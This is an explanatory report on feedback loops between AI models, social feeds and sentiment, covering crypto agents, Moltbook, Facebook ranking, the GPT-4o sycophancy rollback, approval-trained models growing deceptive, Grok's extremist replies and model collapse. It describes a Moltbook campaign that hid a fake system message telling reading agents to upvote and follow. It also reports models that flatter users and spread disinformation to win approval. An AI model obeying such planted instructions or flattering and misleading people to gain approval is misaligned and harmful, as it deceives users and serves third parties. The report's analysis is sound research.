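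### How autonomous and how profitable

Yu and colleagues examined ten crypto projects that advertise AI for investing, including aixbt and Truth Terminal. Only three traded with pooled money, while five gave advice or simulated trades and two did passive tasks such as moving deposits to wherever they earned the most. Even for projects with public wallets, the researchers couldn't tell whether the AI or a person had started a transaction, because the public ledger records only that the wallet made it. Developers they interviewed described most agents as basic connections between a language model and other software. The survey ended in November 2025, so it doesn't cover agents that run on the much stronger models released since then.

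They also calculated profits for 11 projects on the Solana blockchain, including Truth Terminal's GOAT but not AIXBT or LUNA. By February 2026, the projects' own funds were $34.3 million ahead, while the 925,323 wallets that had held their coins were $191.7 million behind, an average of about $207 each. The most successful 1% of the profitable wallets made $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of all gains. This implies total gains of about $2.2 billion and losses of about $2.4 billion, so much more money moved between holders than they lost overall. GOAT's holders were $24.1 million ahead as a group, but the median holder lost one cent.

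The method treats coins received as gifts as purchases, so the results for single wallets are approximate. Two of the three authors work at Pantera, which is less of a concern here than with the correlations because these findings are unflattering to the sector.

Shared enthusiasm for AI agents is a likelier cause of the coins' rise than each agent's own posts, because the coins peaked within a few weeks of one another. If each agent's posts had driven its own coin, the peaks would probably have been more spread out. Successful investing can't explain the rise either, because the projects' funds usually reached their highest value days or weeks after the coins did. At its peak, the largest project, ai16z, had coins worth $2.7 billion, while its fund never exceeded $23 million.

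### Moltbook's posts that aren't opinions

Moltbook, a Reddit-style social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Unlike the agents on TwinMarket's simulated forum, its agents belong to many different owners, who write their instructions. People can also post through an agent's account.

Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, collected 2.19 million posts from Moltbook's first 61 days and found that 62.8% were token transactions. Most of these are a single line of code used to claim an amount of a coin, such as 100 units of CLAW. A program outside Moltbook reads the line and credits the account. The other posts are ordinary text.

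| | Token transactions | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,378,864 | 815,779 |
| Accounts that posted only this kind | 109,959 | 56,417 |
| Median length in characters | 78 | 630 |
| Posts with at least one comment | 8.2% | 61.3% |
| Share of posts on 9 February, the busiest day | 96% | 4% |

Only 3.7% of the accounts did both. This is weak evidence that agents talk up a coin and then trade it, though one owner can use separate accounts for the two activities. Most of the transactions are claims to new coins, not purchases, so they don't show that anyone paid money because of a post.

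Transaction posts would still distort a sentiment signal. Suppose the ordinary posts have an average sentiment of 0.2 and a classifier marks every transaction as neutral. On 9 February, the average for the whole site would have been 0.008. By March, agents were publishing the two kinds at about equal rates, so the average would have been 0.1, a more than twelvefold rise with no change in the sentiment of ordinary posts. A model that measures interest by counting mentions would instead have greatly overstated interest in the coins on 9 February, because it would have counted the flood of claims.

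Floods of identical posts cause a different problem. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study by the security firm 10a Labs, found two campaigns on Moltbook on 31 January, both from the same two accounts and probably run by one person. In one minute, the accounts published 4,999 copies of a slogan about AI agents uniting. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used 122,438 posts from Moltbook's first days, or roughly 10 to 17 a minute. At that rate, 4,999 posts would take five to eight hours. Moltbook introduced a test to verify agents only after the campaigns.

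The other campaign is more of a problem for sentiment analysis, because its 1,884 posts began with a friendly greeting and a classifier would probably count them as positive. When Li and colleagues scored Moltbook posts with a standard classifier, most were neutral, and the positive ones were largely greetings and offers of help. The campaign's posts also contained a hidden instruction, disguised as a system message, for agents that read them to upvote and follow the accounts. At the busiest point, 1,018 of these posts appeared in a minute. If each had received one upvote, together they would have added the same amount to Wagner and Metzler's index as 54 posts, each as popular as their example about the cannabis company.

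No single filter solves all of these problems. Counting each account once a day would have reduced the 4,999 slogans to two at most, but it wouldn't have removed the transactions, since nearly two thirds of accounts posted nothing else. Counting only posts that received a comment would have cut the transactions' share from 63% to about 18%, but owners could then program their agents to comment on one another's posts. Developers face the same problem when they collect such posts to train new language models.

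### Would people follow an agent's mood?

Studies of human crypto investors offer some evidence on the link from posts to purchases. Han, Liu and Sui (2026), in *Social Network and Sentiment Contagion*, analysed the forum Bitcointalk from 2012 to 2022, before language models wrote many posts. They compared what users wrote before and after reading others' replies, within 24 hours. On a scale from −1 to +1, when the replies were one unit more positive, the user's next post was about 0.03 more positive. The effect is small, and the average user in the test had only about 18 such conversations over the decade.

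Randomly chosen conversations that the user had not joined had no effect, so general news is less likely to explain the result, though news discussed only in one thread still could. Han and colleagues also tracked the Bitcoin wallets of 2,550 users. These users bought on 0.93% of days, and replies that were one unit more positive raised the chance of buying the next day by 0.41 percentage points. The mood that users picked up was a bad guide to returns, which tended to be lower after positive replies.

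Bots can influence buyers without posting on social media. Krafft, Della Penna and Pentland (2018), in *An Experimental Study of Cryptocurrency Market Dynamics*, programmed bots to make over 100,000 trades in 217 coins, each for less than a cent. After the bots bought, other traders' purchases rose briefly by hundreds of times the amount the bots had spent, though this was no more than a few dollars each time. Because the researchers controlled when the bots traded, the experiment shows cause and effect, which Pantera's correlations can't. Krafft and colleagues think the exchange's design may have encouraged the copying. Pump.fun, which displays each new trade on its front page, may do the same.

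Evidence on bots that post is weaker. Blockworks' *Crypto returns are worse if Twitter bots drive engagement* describes a study by Tauhid Zaman and Khizar Qureshi of Yale, who examined more than a million tweets about 48 coins. Coins with more bot activity tended to have lower long-term returns. The coin with the most activity gained up to 49% in two months before its returns turned negative. Bots may have inflated these prices, but the owners of weak projects may also be more likely to pay for bots.

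There is good evidence that Truth Terminal's posts changed what people sent it, that human moods spread between investors and precede purchases, and that small trades by bots prompt other trades. But it is still an assumption that people respond to an agent's optimism as they do to a person's, and that they buy enough to move the price.

An agent's owner could test this by withholding half of its posts at random. Suppose each post praises one small coin, the coin's price typically varies by 5% in the following hour, and publishing the post adds 1%. Measuring that effect with a standard error of 0.5% would take 400 drafts, or about 17 days for an agent that writes one every hour. The owner could also compare what influential accounts write after published and withheld posts to measure how much of the agent's opinion comes back as input.

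## Feeds, chat models and posting agents trained on people's reactions

The owner of a crypto agent would need an experiment to learn how people respond to its posts. Social media platforms and chatbot developers collect this information constantly, because each like, comment or thumbs-up can serve as a training label. A feed's ranking program learns which posts people react to and shows more of them. People then react to the changed feed, and those reactions become the labels for the program's next version. A chat model can learn similarly from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but it writes the answers itself.

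These labels record that people reacted, but often not how they felt. A grateful comment and a furious one both count as a comment, although a sentiment classifier would put them at opposite ends of its scale. The loop can therefore change the mood of a platform even though no program in it measures mood. Writers can add to this effect because they see the counts too and may write more of whatever did well, even if the ranking program never changes.

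### Facebook's points for comments

In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would rank its News Feed to encourage "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said research had found that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with one another. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports another motive, based on internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that people might eventually leave.

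Facebook measured the result in points. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment or reshare was worth 30. Facebook then adjusted the points with multipliers based on whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

Suppose a program predicts a 20% chance that you will like a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance that you will comment on it. For a politician's attack on an opponent, the chances are 5% and 4%. If only likes counted, the photo would score four times as high as the attack. With 1 point for a like and 30 for a comment, the photo scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 and the attack scores 0.05 + 1.2 = 1.25, so the attack appears first.

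In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were going viral and that this encouraged publishers to produce more of them. One BuzzFeed list about white people had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it. If Facebook counted every comment as significant, the comments alone were worth as much as 480,000 likes. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to make "bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed also had its own reasons to object, because it depended on Facebook for readers and had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of the year.

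Political parties described the same pressure. Facebook researchers wrote in an internal April 2019 report that one Polish party's social media team had shifted from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and that the team attributed the shift to the new ranking. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

Outside data support only part of this account. Dominik Batorski of the analytics firm Sotrender analyzed Polish parties' official pages, according to a Washington Post article carried by Stars and Stripes (2021). He found that negative posts were more likely to get many shares after 2018, whereas earlier a mix of positive and negative posts had done well. But Civic Platform, one of the two largest parties, had already become more negative in 2015, after losing elections, and its rival, Law and Justice, became more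 positive on its main page after 2018. The party in Facebook's report is anonymous and may have been neither of them, and much of the campaigning took place on unofficial pages. The analysis therefore provides some independent evidence that negative posts became more rewarding, but the main evidence that a party changed its posts for this reason is the party's own account.

Evidence from other countries is also hard to interpret. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the ranking changed. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of local US parties in which shares of Republican posts may have doubled relative to shares of Democratic ones in the first half of 2019, although the Democrats posted more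 often. The researchers had difficulty establishing the cause.

For *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026), Zaman, Couto and Garimella collected lists of the pages and groups that 1,115 US users followed. After the 2018 change, political posts made up a larger share of what these pages published, because the pages published fewer non-political posts. Publishers of recipes and entertainment may have given up on Facebook when their traffic fell. The data cover what the pages posted, not what the ranking program displayed, so they don't show that people saw more politics.

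Facebook later weakened parts of the loop. It gradually cut the weight of the angry emoji from 5 points to zero by October 2020, but anger could still raise a post because the ranking also rewarded comments, including angry ones. In spring 2020, Facebook also stopped favouring civic and health posts for being likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Staff proposed extending this change to other posts, but Zuckerberg did not want to if it reduced engagement.

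### What ranked feeds do to their readers

None of the Facebook evidence measures whether readers' feelings changed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked readers directly in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each of 806 Twitter users, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by the platform's ranking program and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated the tweets in random order.

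The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents (by 0.17). Readers did not prefer the political tweets the program chose, which suggests that their reactions were a poor guide to what they wanted to see. When Milli and colleagues instead ranked tweets by how much readers said they valued them, anger and hostility fell, though this ranking may have favoured tweets that readers already agreed with.

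Feelings right after reading a tweet may not last. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) looked for longer effects in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They paid 4,965 US users of X to spend about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 on a randomly assigned feed, either the ranked one or the chronological one, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first.

Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one changed people's opinions. Of those who switched, 41% had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable to 25% of those who switched and 20% of those who stayed. Across all questions about policy and current events, opinions moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Party loyalty and hostility between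 the parties did not change measurably.

Switching the ranking off had no such effect, although that part of the experiment was three times as large. This is partly because accounts that people start following while using the ranked feed also appear in their chronological feed. At the end of the experiment, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues calculated that people who had tried the ranked feed would see 60% more posts by conservative accounts if they went back to the chronological one.

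So the audience's reactions depend on past rankings as well as the current one, whereas the convergence theorem for retraining assumes they depend only on the current one. A platform that restored its old ranking would not return its audience to how it was before. This could also explain the earlier finding that replacing Facebook's and Instagram's ranked feeds with chronological ones during the 2020 US election had no detectable effect on political attitudes.

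The experiment does not isolate the effect of rewarding reactions. X's ranking program showed posts with an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, but it also favoured conservative posts and showed fewer than half as many posts from news organisations. Some of these differences may come from other choices by the company. The people who had chosen the chronological feed might also differ from other users in ways that made them easier to influence, though adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics did not remove the difference.

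*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a different ranking could reduce hostility. The researchers used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives. Two moved up posts with qualities such as curiosity and reasoning, and one of those also moved down insults and outrage. The other three added news from credible outlets, or replaced political posts with ones that contradicted party stereotypes or were likely to interest both parties.

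Together, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The change is small, but the gap has grown by only about 0.6 points a year in recent decades. In an earlier ten-day experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues moved polarizing posts lower in people's feeds and narrowed the gap by 2.1 points.

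Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes and found effects on three. Chance alone would produce an average of 0.5 false positives, so at least some of the three effects are probably real, but the one on hostility could still be due to chance. Participants also reported slightly fewer positive experiences, and their well-being did not change. They spent 0.32 minutes more per day on X, but 0.37 minutes less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, so a platform would not necessarily lose engagement by adopting such a ranking.

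A few thousand participants are too few to affect what writers post or what a platform's ranking program learns. These experiments therefore measure how a feed affects its readers, but not what happens when the ranking program is trained on those readers' changed reactions. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a whole platform changed its ranking, because writers would have a reason to adapt.

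### An experiment with the whole loop

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a small feed that used people's reactions to rank articles. They showed each of 1,534 participants ten articles about the same event from outlets across the political spectrum. Participants clicked on one article and could then say that they would like or share it. Their choices moved the article up the list for later participants.

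In the neutral version, everyone saw the same list and each click was worth one point. In the other version, people on the left, in the centre and on the right had separate lists, and a click followed by a like or share was worth 101 points.

In a preliminary experiment with 432 participants and randomly ordered lists, an article was about 9% more likely to get a click than the one just below it, so the first of ten was about 2.2 times as likely to get a click as the last. People with extreme views liked or shared roughly half of the articles they opened, compared with 30–40% for everyone else. If each like or share adds 100 points, a click by someone with extreme views is worth 51 points on average, while a click by someone who reacts 35% of the time is worth 36. The person with extreme views therefore has 1.4 times as much influence over what the next reader sees.

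With separate lists and rewards for reactions, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side and 15–20% less often on centrist ones. In D'Ignazi and colleagues' simulations of the same feed, the loop settled at a more extreme fixed point after 200 to 300 readers.

D'Ignazi and colleagues ran only three independent lists for each topic and version, too few for a significant result if each list counts as one observation, although the result holds when they count blocks of 10 to 50 clicks instead. The experiment also introduced separate lists and the reward for reactions at the same time, and in the simulations the separate lists increased the divide between left and right more than the reward did. The experiment measured what people chose to read, so we can't tell whether their opinions or feelings changed too.

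### AI users who divided without a ranking program

Divided networks may have causes other than ranking. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a platform with 500 AI users, all running on GPT-4o-mini and given personas based on respondents to a US election survey. Over 10,000 steps, the users wrote posts about news headlines, reposted one another and chose whom to follow.

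About 92% of the users' follow links were to members of their own party. Larooij and Törnberg reported this as a score of −0.84, which is cross-party links minus same-party links, divided by all links. A tenth of the users had 75–80% of all followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90% of all reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was 0.11, so partisanship accounted for only about 1% of the variation in follower counts.

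Half of each user's timeline on Larooij and Törnberg's basic platform consisted of popular posts from accounts the user didn't follow. This is a simple form of engagement ranking, although they describe the platform as free of recommendation algorithms. The version that showed those posts in chronological order instead is a better test of a platform without such ranking. Attention became much more equal in that version, and the most popular user had 56 followers on average instead of 203. But the parties remained as separate as before, and the link between partisanship and popularity became stronger.

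Five other changes also helped little. Favouring posts that showed empathy and reasoning did the most to connect the parties, reducing same-party links from 92% to about 87%, but it also concentrated attention on the few posts that scored well. Showing more posts from the other party had almost no effect, because users kept engaging with their own side.

Larooij and Törnberg's explanation is that reposts build the network. Users discover accounts through reposts by people they already follow, and the accounts they then follow determine what they see and repost next. On X, accounts that people discovered through the ranked feed similarly stayed in their chronological feed, but the loop in the simulation works without a ranking program.

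The simulated users may be more loyal to their party than real people, because language models may exaggerate the partisan personas they are given. Two other language models produced the same general patterns, but they could exaggerate personas too. The personas also fixed each user's politics in advance, so the simulation can show a network dividing but not people changing their minds. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, using AI agents to compare possible changes to a feed before testing them on people.

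### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, behaviour that AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew it within days and, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It published a more detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

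OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to rate their answers. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this signal, together with changes to the model's memory and training data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. According to the first account, OpenAI already used such ratings to shape its models, so the update probably strengthened an existing loop.

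Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together. In an invented example, somebody asks about a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on expected user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. The flattering answer gets the higher total once user ratings make up more than 43% of the weight. If their weight starts at 20% and each of two changes adds 15 percentage points, the flattering answer gets the higher total only when both changes are made.

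OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem for different reasons. The model did well on the standard tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial relied on user ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which are close to what the new reward signal had trained the model to obtain, so a model that had learned to please people would do well. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it.

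On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

This episode shows that people's reactions changed a model, but not that the model changed people's sentiment. OpenAI wrote that the update could validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. That would be a serious effect on users' moods, but OpenAI published no measurements of it. The accounts also cover only one round of the loop. For a second round, OpenAI would have had to train another model on people's ratings of the flattering one, and neither account mentions this.

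OpenAI said it would revise how it collects feedback and give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop training on reactions. The change should help when flattery pleases people at first and later disappoints them, as when someone invests in the poor business plan. It should help less with people who enjoy constant agreement and remain satisfied. OpenAI also planned to let users choose among personalities and adjust the model with real-time feedback, which could move the problem from one shared model to each user's own settings.

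OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some models early, and treat problems such as sycophancy and dishonesty as reasons to block a release even when user trials look good. Neither account gives the weight of user ratings before or after the rollback, so outsiders can't calculate how strong the feedback was or how much OpenAI has reduced it.

### Agents that write for an audience

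A posting agent can learn from reactions even if nobody retrains it. In an experiment by Pan and colleagues (2024), a language model revised its posts based on how engaging they had been. Over successive rounds, the posts became more engaging and also more toxic, although the model's parameters stayed the same. This feedback loop runs through live input, which includes the record of earlier posts, so a developer who tested the model before launch could easily miss it. An agent with a real audience, such as Grok when it replies to people on X, could in principle receive such a record too.

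El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, retrained small versions of two open models, Qwen and Llama, on an audience's choices. Byrd's learning trader was rewarded only for profit, whereas these models learned from approval itself. They wrote two versions of each text: sales pitches for 1,024 products, campaign statements for 1,024 candidates and social media posts about 1,024 news articles.

GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different biographies, who each explained what they thought of the two versions and picked one. El and Zou trained the models to write more like the version that most of the audience had picked. A second method also trained the models to predict the audience's comments. Models trained this way beat their untrained versions in 50.5–57.5% of comparisons on new material, depending on the model and task.

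GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged before and after training with the second method.

| Task and problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
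| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the prompts told the models to be truthful. Disinformation rose most in Qwen's social media posts, where it nearly tripled from about 17 to 49 posts out of 1,024. In one case, the trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people, while the article gave the death toll as at least 78. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by more than a quarter, so a model doesn't always have to mislead people to win them over.

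Some of the increases are too small to mean much. Llama's misrepresentation in sales rose by only about three pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked each set three times, and twice it flagged the trained and untrained models equally often. El and Zou's summary also pairs gains and harms that come from different models. It lists a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the model with that gain had a rise of 5.7%, and the 14% comes from the other training method. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama and the rise in disinformation from Qwen.

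The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, education and income instead of by biographies. Populist rhetoric and misrepresentation again rose, by 19% and 18% on average. Disinformation in election messages did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

El and Zou tested one part of the simulation with real people. In 925 comparisons of product descriptions by the trained and untrained Llama, people chose the trained model's version 56.2% of the time, close to the simulated audience's 55.9%. So the training made the descriptions more appealing to people, but El and Zou did not test whether people also prefer the misleading campaign messages or news posts. They acknowledge that readers who know the facts might reject those. GPT-4o-mini may also favour writing that resembles its own.

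OpenAI did not let El and Zou train one of its models on the election task because its fine-tuning service blocks election content. They found no similar restriction on training models to sell products or attract engagement.

In this experiment, the audience's choices changed the models, but the audience's personas were fixed. The simulated customers also never received the products they chose. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product information did not mention the material. A real buyer who received a case made of something else might return it and leave a bad review. If the seller also trained the model on returns and reviews, that later feedback would counteract the buyer's initial choice and could teach the model to stop inventing details. Someone who believes a false news post usually has nothing to return, so a model that writes such posts may never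 get that later feedback.

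## Language models that read posts written by language models

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies on X when users tag it in a thread. On 8 July 2025, it praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online. PolitiFact reports that Grok made the surname remarks after a troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg called children killed in a Texas flood "future fascists".

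xAI apologised four days later. According to the text in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the cause was an update to code that runs before the language model and is independent of it. For 16 hours, outdated code made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* quotes some of the instructions Grok had received. One was to "reply to the post just like a human", and another described it as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. The effect, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, was that Grok mirrored the tone and context of the posts it answered.

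Each reply then became part of the thread that Grok read before writing the next one. A bot that copied a thread's tone exactly would have a gain of 1, so its replies would never move a hostile thread back towards neutral. But outsiders can't tell how much of the extremism came from the threads, because an instruction to offend people could also produce offensive replies in a polite thread.

The second incident began when users asked Grok 4, a new model that xAI released on 9 July, for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme. Tech Edition's *Grok chatbot now barred from referencing Elon Musk or calling itself Hitler* (2025) shows a 13 July test in which the most expensive version, at $300 a month, answered "Hitler". Grok's posts had led people to write about Grok, and within five days their writing had changed its answers.

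This loop ran through live search. xAI released Grok 4 only a day after the original posts, so the model could hardly have learned of them in training. xAI also fixed the problem by changing the model's instructions rather than retraining it, according to its statement on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025). It told Grok that other people's statements about it on the web and X "cannot be trusted" and that it should not search for them. This breaks the loop for questions about Grok itself, but not for the other subjects Grok looks up on X.

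### How much of the text comes from models

Each cycle of a loop through training data takes months or years. Developers collect text from the web and train a model, people use the model to write new text, and developers collect that text to train the next model. The strength of this loop depends partly on how much of the new text comes from models.

Users of a browser extension from Pangram, a company that sells AI detectors, agreed to share 1,002,627 posts of at least 50 words that they came across while browsing five platforms. PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows* (2026) reports that 13.8% of these posts were AI-generated, rising to 25.7% for posts of more than 250 words. In 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, Pangram's chief executive says this is probably a lower bound, because people who install a detector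 are more likely to block accounts that post AI text.

*AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) used an open Pangram detector on 995,629 LinkedIn posts. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cover the web as a whole, using the same detector on pages from the Common Crawl archive. The earliest figure below comes from *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

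| Text | Period | Flagged as AI | Human text wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (Sun and colleagues) | January 2022–July 2024 | about 2.5% | 1.7% |
| LinkedIn posts (Wu and colleagues) | June 2025–February 2026 | 23.2% | 6.6% |
| Posts on five platforms (Pangram) | 2026 | 13.8% | 0.01%, by its own estimate |
| English web pages (Bestvater and colleagues) | July 2026 | 10% | about 1% |
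| All web pages (Visokay and colleagues) | August 2026 | 24%, after correction | corrected for |

Allowing for the detectors' errors could lower these estimates considerably. If the detector wrongly flagged 6.6% of the human posts on LinkedIn and missed no AI text, about 18% of the posts were AI-generated, not 23%. On Reddit, humans could have written most of the text that Sun and colleagues' detector flagged, which would leave a true AI share of about 1%. A developer also can't assume that an error rate measured on one kind of text holds for another. The open detector made far more mistakes on LinkedIn posts than on web pages, though the teams set it up differently.

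Detectors also miss some AI text. Visokay and colleagues corrected for this, which may partly explain why their figure is so much higher than Bestvater and colleagues'. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the AI share of the web has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in more than a third of pages dated after ChatGPT's release.

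The evidence conflicts on how much of the text on Reddit, the source of many sentiment signals in earlier sections, is written by AI. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) examined long comments from 2022 to 2024 and found that the monthly share flagged as AI text peaked at up to about 8.5% in single forums. The highest peak was in a forum for teenagers where the detector had flagged comments even before ChatGPT, many of them repetitive and unpunctuated, so it may include human-written comments. But the threshold was strict, and a slightly looser one doubled the overall estimate. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026), posts from 2024–25 received almost the same detector scores as posts from 2021–22. Pangram's newer data put AI text at 11.6% of top-level Reddit posts but less than 2% of replies.

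We can infer little about very short posts from any of these figures. "Is $SNDL gonna go to the moon???" has seven words, fewer than the 50 that Pangram needs.

### How rare opinions disappear

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) drew wide attention to the risk of training on model-written text with an article in *Nature* on what they called model collapse. To see how it can start, suppose a forum has 100 posts about a company, 98 favourable and two warning of fraud. A model learns these proportions and writes 100 new posts, each with a 2% chance of being a warning. The next model learns only from the new posts.

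Suppose each model in a chain reproduces the share of warnings it finds in 100 posts sampled from the previous model, and 2% of the first model's posts are warnings. The chance that the first sample contains no warnings is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. The next model would then give warnings a probability of zero, and no later model in the chain could bring them back. If some warnings survive, they can still be lost in a later round. Warnings disappear by the fifth round in just over half of such chains, and by the tenth in about 70%.

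Warnings disappear because of sampling error, not because any model in the chain is biased toward favourable posts. Averaged over many chains, the share of warnings stays at 2%, because in a few chains they become common by chance. The convergence theorem for retraining excludes sampling error by assuming unlimited data. A bigger dataset helps only if it contains more examples of the rare view. Two warnings among a million posts have the same 13% chance of vanishing in the first round.

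Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the model mixes up different kinds of data and its output no longer resembles the original data. Shumailov's team also fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new version on the previous one's output. According to *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), the models' error on real text rose at first but levelled off at 12.5–50% above the first model's. Later versions also wrote text that the first would never have produced.

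Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers don't throw away old data. If the forum's original posts stay in the training set, the second model learns from 200 posts and the third from 300. The two warnings never disappear, and the sampling error in each new batch moves the overall proportions by a half, then a third, then a quarter as much as the error in the original posts did. The variance therefore grows as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64 times the variance from the original posts alone. The typical error is at most 28% larger, however many rounds follow. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this result to many kinds of statistical model.

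The forum calculation assumes that models copy the proportions without bias. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) shows that if generated data differ systematically from real data, training on a mixture of the two still harms the model unless the generated share shrinks towards zero. If warnings make up 2% of real posts but only 1% of generated ones, they make up 1.5% of a training set that is half generated. Collecting ten times as much of the same mixture doesn't change that percentage.

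Much of the remaining disagreement is about how to define model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in error to an error that grows without limit. Researchers broadly agree that models collapse if generated data replace real data in every round. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves this for normally distributed data, and finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. But *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse. The two papers are compatible if the second uses a broader definition, since real data can stop errors from growing without limit and still leave the model somewhat worse.

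Schaeffer and colleagues think the catastrophic scenarios are unrealistic but take the loss of rare cases seriously. Keeping old data is only a partial remedy for sentiment, because posts from before 2022 contain no opinions about a company founded in 2026.

### Training on popular posts

Human posts can also harm a model if developers choose the wrong ones. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested this with posts from X. Their "junk" set contained posts of fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words) with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes combined. The control set contained posts of more than 100 tokens with no reactions. The researchers further trained four small open models on about 1.2 million tokens from one set or the other, then briefly retrained them to follow instructions. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B.

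| Test | Before | After control posts | After junk posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, with written reasoning (% correct) | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Finding the common words in a long text (score) | 91.8 | 83.7 | 52.3 |
| Following harmful instructions (risk score) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
| Psychopathy on a personality test (score) | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |

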